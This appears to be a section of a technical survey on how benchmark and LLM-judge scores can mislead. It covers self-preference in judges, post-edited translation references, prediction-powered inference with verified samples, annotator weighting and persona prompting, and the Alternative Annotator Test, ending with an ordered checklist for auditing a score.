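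Comparing judges on the same answer rules out the explanation that a model simply writes better answers, but it doesn't show whether the model's judgments of those answers are correct. Suppose only one model's training data included a recent drug warning. That model will include the warning in its answer and correctly rank that answer higher. A model with incorrect information about the drug will also include it and rank that answer higher. Only a medical check could distinguish the two cases, and Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review.

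Tasks that a program can check avoid this problem. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied answers that failed specific requirements, such as passing a test of their code. Some judges were over 50% more likely to mark a failed requirement as met when the answer was their own. For example, such a judge that wrongly passed 20% of other models' failures would pass over 30% of its own. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective requirements, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points.

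Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues offer a different explanation for such mistakes in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). A judge that couldn't answer a question correctly may also be bad at judging other answers to it. They took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of two and replaced it with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge chose the replacement as often as it had chosen its own answer, favouring itself did not cause the original mistakes.

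This control removed about 90% of the measured self-preference, though half of the individual tests still showed a significant bias. In translation, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average 42.4% chance of being better, only 3.1 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. In news summarisation the effect reversed, and GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones. GPT-5 labelled which summaries were inferior, so the summarisation results depend on another model's judgements.

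The 90% that the control subtracts can still raise benchmark scores. If the judge and the substitute model share a misconception, the judge will choose its own wrong answer as often as the substitute's, and the control will subtract that mistake from the measured bias. Roytburg and colleagues isolate favouritism towards a judge's own text, but a benchmark score also rises when the judge shares the errors of the model being evaluated.

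Two other 2026 studies found no consistent self-preference. In *PADMÉ*, a benchmark for judges of AI agents, three models judged their own runs and other models' runs. One was 9.1 points more accurate on its own runs, and the other two were 0.6 and 15.7 points less accurate. These differences mostly tracked how difficult the runs were to judge. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* compared the scores ten judges gave to their own text and to other models' text. Three judges scored their own text significantly higher and two significantly lower, but the apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

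There is strong evidence that changing the judge can change a model's score, especially when the judge and the model are related, but the evidence that judges specifically favour their own text is weaker. The distinction may not matter to someone choosing between two models with similar scores, since either effect can put the wrong one ahead.

### References that began as machine translations

Translation researchers often score systems with BLEU, a metric that counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. To save money, companies often have people correct a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. If the draft says "the physician advised", the translator may leave it alone, although "the doctor suggested" would be just as good. If the corrected draft is used as the reference, a system related to the one that wrote the draft is more likely to match it.

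Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, describe this problem at Amazon, where the available corrections had been made to an older system's drafts. They trained a newer model to translate English into Hindi. Training it to imitate the corrected drafts raised the share of passages that passed all seven quality checks by only 1.8 percentage points. A method that learned from the corrections without imitating the drafts raised that share by 14.9 points, and professional translators found a similar gain of 13.8 points.

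Much of that gain came from replacing formal words with conversational ones. Dhaipule and colleagues point out that a correct replacement can lower BLEU if the reference uses different wording. They therefore scored translations without references, using a judge from a different model family to reduce self-preference.

References written by people are no longer a reliable standard either. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined annual translation competitions in which experts rated the human reference alongside the competing translations. The human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. Across the three years, between 19% and 87% of reference passages contained at least one error, depending on the language pair.

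Kim and colleagues tested how metrics respond to errors by scoring the same translations against clean references and deliberately damaged ones. The best learned metrics usually gave lower scores with the damaged reference, as they should. They did worst when GPT-5.5 had swapped names in the reference, such as "Pablo Picasso" for "Vicente Siso", but even then they gave a higher score with the damaged reference only about a quarter of the time. An older metric called chrF, which counts shared character sequences, did so 98% of the time, and its scores rose by an average of 43 points out of 100.

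That increase is too large to come from the names alone. Replacing the whole reference with one in another language lowered chrF by only 40 points. The altered references must have matched the translations in other ways, perhaps because GPT-5.5 had reworded them. If so, the test may have measured the benefit of resembling machine-written text more than the effect of a wrong name.

Neither translation study directly measured how much a machine-written reference helps related systems. Researchers could measure this by having people and several models translate the same passages independently, then scoring every system against each set of references. If GPT-based systems scored higher only when GPT had written the references, while expert ratings of their translations stayed the same, the extra points would come from resembling GPT's translations.

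## Corrections that use more, different or better-checked labels

Adding labels doesn't necessarily make an agreement score a better guide to accuracy. Discussion between annotators can also make their labels more consistent without showing that the labels are right. The result of testing a correction depends on the standard used to judge it, because a score that moves closer to one group's opinions may move further from another's, or from the truth.

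### Checking a random sample of labels

For tasks with checkable answers, the most direct correction is to verify a subset of the labels. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small verified sample with many cheaper labels.

Suppose a benchmark has $N$ items with only their original gold labels, and reviewers have established the right answers to another $n$ items drawn at random. Let $g$ be 1 when a model's output agrees with the gold label and 0 otherwise, and let $c$ be 1 when the output is correct and 0 otherwise. The estimate of the model's accuracy is

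$$\hat{a} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (c_j - g_j).$$

The first term is the ordinary agreement score. The second term is the average difference between correctness and agreement on the verified items.

In the earlier example, Model A is right 95% of the time, and Model B imitates labels that are only 90% correct. With 10,000 unverified items and 400 verified ones, A's agreement score is about 86%. On about 9.5% of the verified items, A is right and the label is wrong, and on about 0.5% A shares the label's mistake, so A's average correction is +9 points. B repeats the label's mistake on 9.7% of the verified items and is right where the label is wrong on 0.3%, so its correction is −9.4 points.

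| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement score | 86.0% | 97.0% |
| Combined estimate | 95.0% | 87.6% |
| Standard error of the combined estimate | 1.56 points | 1.52 points |
| Standard error from scoring only the 400 verified items | 1.09 points | 1.65 points |

The combined estimate recovers both true accuracies on average and puts A ahead. But reviewers would have gotten a more precise result for A by ignoring the 10,000 old labels and scoring it on the 400 verified items alone.

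The old labels add noise because, on yes-or-no questions, $c - g$ is nonzero exactly when the label is wrong. That happens on 10% of items whichever model is scored, so the correction has a standard error of about 1.5 points for both models. The standard error from scoring only the verified items depends on how often the model is wrong, which is 5% for A and 12.4% for B. The combined estimate therefore helps only when the labels are wrong less often than the model, and it becomes less useful as models become more accurate than their labellers.

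Giving the old labels less weight solves this problem. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) does this by multiplying every $g$ by a weight $\lambda$. Any fixed weight gives the right answer on average, even if the labels are biased, and a well-chosen one makes the estimate at least as precise as one from the verified items alone. In this example the best weights are about 0.30 for A and 0.77 for B, and the standard errors fall to 0.95 and 1.51 points. Matching that precision without the old labels would take about 530 verified items for A and 480 for B, so the 10,000 old labels save reviewers from checking roughly 130 more items for A and 80 for B.

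Better labels would further reduce the number of true labels needed, but *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier result that such corrections can at most halve that number when an LLM judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates.

### Choosing what to verify

The correction works only if the verified items are a random sample. In the MMLU study, the key was wrong on at least 91% of the questions where 12 models unanimously disagreed with it, but probably on only about 3% of questions overall. Using only the disputed questions to correct a score would greatly exaggerate the error rate. The reviewers also have to avoid repeating the original annotators' mistakes, because an error that both groups make adds nothing to $c - g$.

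*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many verified items a study needs, and warns that researchers who treat the cheap labels as correct will plan for too few. Small samples are a particular problem for scores on separate subjects. Spreading 400 verified questions evenly over MMLU's 57 subjects would leave about seven per subject. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, narrow the margins of error by using verified labels from related tasks. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, use the cheap labels only for the kinds of item on which they are informative.

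To learn which of two models is more accurate, reviewers can verify only items on which the models' outputs differ. Items with identical outputs add nothing to the gap, which equals

$$P(\text{outputs differ}) \times \big[P(\text{A right} \mid \text{differ}) - P(\text{B right} \mid \text{differ})\big].$$

If A's and B's mistakes are unrelated, their outputs differ on 16.2% of items, and A is right on 72.9% of those. The accuracy gap between them is therefore 0.162 × (0.729 − 0.271), or 7.4 points. Verifying 400 randomly chosen disagreements gives an estimate of this gap with a standard error of about 0.7 points, compared with 2.0 points for 400 ordinary items. The unweighted combined estimate has the largest standard error, 2.9 points, because each wrong label usually raises A's correction and lowers B's.

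Reviewing only the items on which two models disagree reduces reviewers' work most when the models are close on a leaderboard. If two models differ on 10% of items and one leads by one percentage point, reviewers need to check about 4,000 random items for that lead to be twice its standard error, but only about 400 items if they check only disagreements. Checking only disagreements shows which model is more accurate, but not how accurate either one is.

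### When people's judgements are the standard

Many tasks have no independently checkable answers, so researchers use people's judgements instead. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing body of work that combines cheap verdicts from LLM judges with a smaller amount of human feedback. The same formula then corrects for differences between the judge and the human raters. If the raters favour confident answers or share a misconception, the corrected score will reflect that preference or error.

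Whether style adjustment helps also depends on the reference labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that removing a judge's preference for length helped when the reference labels did not reflect the same preference, and hurt when they did.

### Weighting annotators to match a population

When a label records an opinion, a developer may want the annotators to match the people who will use the system. If the pool of annotators is unbalanced, the developer can give more weight to labels from under-represented groups.

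Suppose half of a forum's members are under 40, but 90 of the 100 annotators who label a comment are under 40. Of the younger annotators, 40% call the comment toxic, compared with 80% of the older ones. That makes 36 + 8 = 44 "toxic" votes out of 100, so the gold label is "not toxic". Weighting the annotators to match the forum gives each younger one a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each older one 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted share of "toxic" votes is then 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%, and the label changes to "toxic".

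Half of the result now depends on ten people. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 6.8 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 47% to 73%, and a different ten older annotators could have reversed the label. Most datasets have far fewer than 100 annotators per item. If five annotators were drawn at random from this pool for each comment, 59% of comments would have no older annotator whose label could be given extra weight. Weighting is therefore more practical for averages over many items, such as the HUMAINE leaderboard's overall ranking, than for individual labels.

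Weighting also assumes that a group's annotators judge the way the rest of the group would. Ten older people who do online labelling work may not resemble the forum's older members. Weighting by demographic traits also can't correct for differences those traits don't predict, and these made up nearly all of the variation in the PluriHarms data.

Weighting annotators to match the population does not reliably make factual labels more accurate, because population figures contain no information about who is right. Suppose 60% of the younger annotators and 70% of the older ones believe that the Earth is closer to the sun in the northern summer. Under any weighting, 60% to 70% of the vote goes to the wrong answer. If only one group held the misconception, weighting would improve the label when that group was over-represented among the annotators and make it worse when the group was under-represented.

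### Predicting each annotator's label

Another approach is to keep every annotator's labels and train a model to predict each annotator's separately. The model can be a shared network with a separate output for each annotator, or take a learned description of the annotator as an extra input.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses such predictions to let developers choose whose views count. A forum could specify a jury of twelve that is half women and includes three people over 60. The system draws annotators with those traits from its data, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and combines the predictions into a verdict. Developers therefore choose the jury explicitly, whereas the result of a majority vote depends on who happened to label the data.

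Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, give the demographic information a larger role. Their model, DEM-MoE, contains several small networks called experts. For each rating, it combines the text with learned descriptions of the annotator and the annotator's demographic groups. A gate then selects the two or three most relevant experts, and the prediction comes from

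$$h = \sum_{j \in \text{selected}} p_j f_j(x),$$

where $f_j(x)$ is expert $j$'s output and $p_j$ is the weight the gate gives it. Annotators with similar backgrounds can share experts, so the model can learn from a group's other members when it has few ratings from one person.

Xu and colleagues tested DEM-MoE on five datasets by measuring the average distance between its predictions and each annotator's ratings. DEM-MoE had the lowest error for every type of demographic group on a large toxicity dataset. It also did best on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, except when they grouped annotators by race. On politeness it only tied with the best models for gender and education, and on chatbot safety a fine-tuned Llama model did better. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods but did much worse on toxicity.

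The test texts were new, but annotator overlap between the training and test data was 85% to 92% on four of the datasets. A model could do well on those four by learning that a particular person is strict, without learning anything about that person's group. The toxicity result is stronger evidence because the overlap was only 40%.

In a study by Orlikowski and colleagues, neither demographics nor annotators' IDs helped a model predict the ratings of new annotators. For annotators the model had already seen, IDs helped, and adding demographics brought no further improvement. On texts that divided the annotators, a model given IDs also came closer to the actual spread of ratings than a model given only the text or the demographic profiles.

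These models are therefore better at reproducing disagreements among their own annotators than at predicting how people missing from the annotator pool would disagree. If a dataset has only three annotators over 60, a jury with six seats for that age group will mostly reflect those three people's views.

The trials also measure resemblance by design. A model gets credit for correctly predicting an annotator's label even when the label is wrong. This scoring makes sense for opinions. On a factual question, such a model can show which annotators tend to give the same wrong answer, but not that the answer is wrong.

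### Telling a judge to answer as a particular group

Recruiting more annotators is expensive, so some researchers instead tell an LLM judge to answer as a member of a group. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this on ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, mostly from POPQUORN. They used 23 open models, of which eleven were base models and twelve were further trained to follow instructions.

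For each text, a model assigned probabilities to the five points on the rating scale. The researchers compared these probabilities with the ratings from a real group, using a similarity score that Santurkar and colleagues had applied to opinion surveys. The score is lower the further ratings would have to move along the scale for the two to match. The researchers made the comparison with and without a line in the prompt such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White."

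Without a profile, all the models matched college-educated annotators best, and most matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones. Adding a profile slightly improved ten of the eleven base models. It made almost no difference on average for the instruction-trained models, but it moved them slightly closer to White annotators and men, and further from Black annotators, Asian annotators and women. The largest drop in similarity was 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1, on offensiveness for profiles of Black women.

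The instruction-trained models seem to have followed stereotypes about who takes offence. Here are some of the results, converted to points on the five-point scale:

| Task and profile | Group's actual difference from the average rating | Change caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Offensiveness, woman | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Politeness, Black | +0.11 | +0.01 |
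| Politeness, Asian | −0.11 | +0.12 |

The profile for women raised the models' offensiveness ratings, although women's actual ratings were almost exactly average. Most profiles raised the models' politeness ratings, which brought them closer to people's ratings because they had started too low for everyone. A profile can therefore bring a model's ratings closer to a group's by correcting a general error, without capturing anything distinctive about the group.

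Unequal numbers of annotators can also make a judge look biased. Suppose a judge gives each of the five ratings a probability of 20%. If five people from one group rate a text 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the judge matches them perfectly and its similarity is 1. Now suppose a second group holds the same range of views, but only one of its members rated the text. That rating is on average 1.6 steps away from the judge's prediction, so the similarity averages 1 − 1.6/4, or 0.6. The similarity is 0.4 lower for the second group only because fewer of its members rated the text.

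Many texts had only one Black or one Asian annotator. To remove this effect, Occhipinti and colleagues kept one randomly chosen rating per group for each text and repeated the comparison 20 times. The gaps between groups shrank considerably for the base models, and a few reversed. They also shrank for the instruction-trained models, but all of these still matched White annotators best. The direction of that racial gap therefore seems real, though its original size was partly a product of the data.

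Unequal numbers matter less for the effect of adding a profile, because the researchers compared predictions with and without the profile to the same human ratings. The effect depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt presented the profile as an interview answer ("I am White"), adding it made the instruction-trained models' average match worse for all sixteen groups. Maurer and colleagues' reanalysis of POPQUORN showed that the groups' actual differences in offensiveness ratings are also uncertain.

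Xu and colleagues found that ratings from models prompted with profiles matched human ratings moderately well, and that the best way to mix them into training data varied by dataset. A developer who wants such ratings to stand in for groups missing from an annotator pool would still need real annotators from those groups to check them, which limits the savings.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

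Developers often report that an LLM judge agrees with people 80% of the time, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with one another. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test of whether a judge can replace a human annotator.

At least three people and the judge label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the judge and that person match the remaining annotators. Suppose two annotators and the judge call a comment toxic, and the third annotator does not. When the test leaves out the third annotator, the judge wins because it matches both of the others and the third matches neither. When the test leaves out either of the first two, the judge ties with that annotator because they gave the same label.

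Let $\rho_{\text{judge}}$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person left out, and $\rho_{\text{human}}$ the share on which that person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge beats that annotator if a significance test supports

$$\rho_{\text{judge}} > \rho_{\text{human}} - \varepsilon.$$

The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, after a correction for multiple tests. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. A judge can therefore pass while doing somewhat worse than the people it replaces, and the allowance is largest for the most reliable annotators because they cost the most.

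On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with some form of prompting. But results varied within datasets. For images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on features related to colour but had difficulty with shape, so passing on one question is only weak evidence of passing on another.

The test measures resemblance to the annotators. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with a fixed set of labels, the ideal judge always predicts the annotators' majority vote. Suppose three crowdworkers agree on every item and are all wrong on 10% of them. A judge that is always right loses on that 10% and ties on the rest, so $\rho_{\text{judge}}$ is 0.90 and $\rho_{\text{human}}$ is 1. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the two sides of the inequality are equal, and this judge will usually fail. A judge that copies the crowdworkers' labels, including the mistakes,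 ties on every item and passes.

A milder form of the problem appears in real ratings of whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources. The annotators gave the top score 89% of the time, and a small Mistral model that also gave mostly top scores was the only model to pass the basic version of the test. Yet its scores correlated at only 0.12 with the human scores on that dataset, the lowest of the six models. The paper suggests an adjustment for such lopsided labels.

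### When passing the test tracks accuracy

The original test requires the same people to label every item, but *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) does not. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures how much agreement changes. A judge passes if disagreement rises by no more than about 10%. With each model's best prompt, 95 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed.

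One of the 20 datasets, a set of photographs called CIFAR-10H, had known correct labels. Its human annotators were right 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. On this task, then, resembling the annotators closely tracked being correct. This is probably because people often misidentify blurry photographs independently of one another, so the majority is usually right. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect errors the judge shares with the annotators.

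Passing also doesn't show that a judge matches every group. On the DICES safety ratings, four judges passed when the test drew labels from all the annotators, but only one of them passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. Failing means that the test couldn't establish an acceptable match. The standard may have been stricter for this group, because the test permits a rise in disagreement proportional to the disagreement already present, and in the original DICES analysis, Latine raters agreed with one another most on one standard measure.

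The quality of the annotators also affects the result. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human agreement, corrected for chance, fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2, a level the DICES labels barely reach. Both papers recommend reporting human agreement alongside the result.

### An order of checks for an existing score

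To find out whether one model's lead over another is real, an evaluator can first run checks that need only the benchmark and the models' outputs, and collect new labels only if the answer is still unclear.

| Check | Data needed |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide whether the labels record facts or opinions | The guidelines and a few dozen items |
| 2. Compare the lead with its margin of error and, for facts, with twice the label error rate | Both scores, the number of items and an estimated error rate |
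| 3. For facts, verify a random sample of the items on which the models differ | Both models' outputs and independently established answers |
| 4. For facts, count how often each model repeats a wrong label | A random verified sample with its original labels |
| 5. Score the same outputs with different annotators, or with an unrelated judge | New labels or verdicts on the same items |
| 6. Score rewritten answers with the same content | Access to the raters, judge or reward model, and a check that the rewrites kept the content |
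| 7. For opinions, weight the labels to match the intended users | Individual labels, annotators' profiles and population figures |

For a factual benchmark, the third check can establish which model is more accurate on those items. The later checks may explain why the original score was misleading, but they can't change that result unless the verified answers are wrong. For an opinion benchmark, the fifth and seventh checks matter most, and the developer has to choose the population before seeing which model each choice favours.

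Outsiders can run the first four checks even when a benchmark publishes only one merged label per item, if they can get the models' outputs. The seventh check requires records of which annotator gave which label, so if the benchmark's makers discarded those, someone has to collect the labels again.
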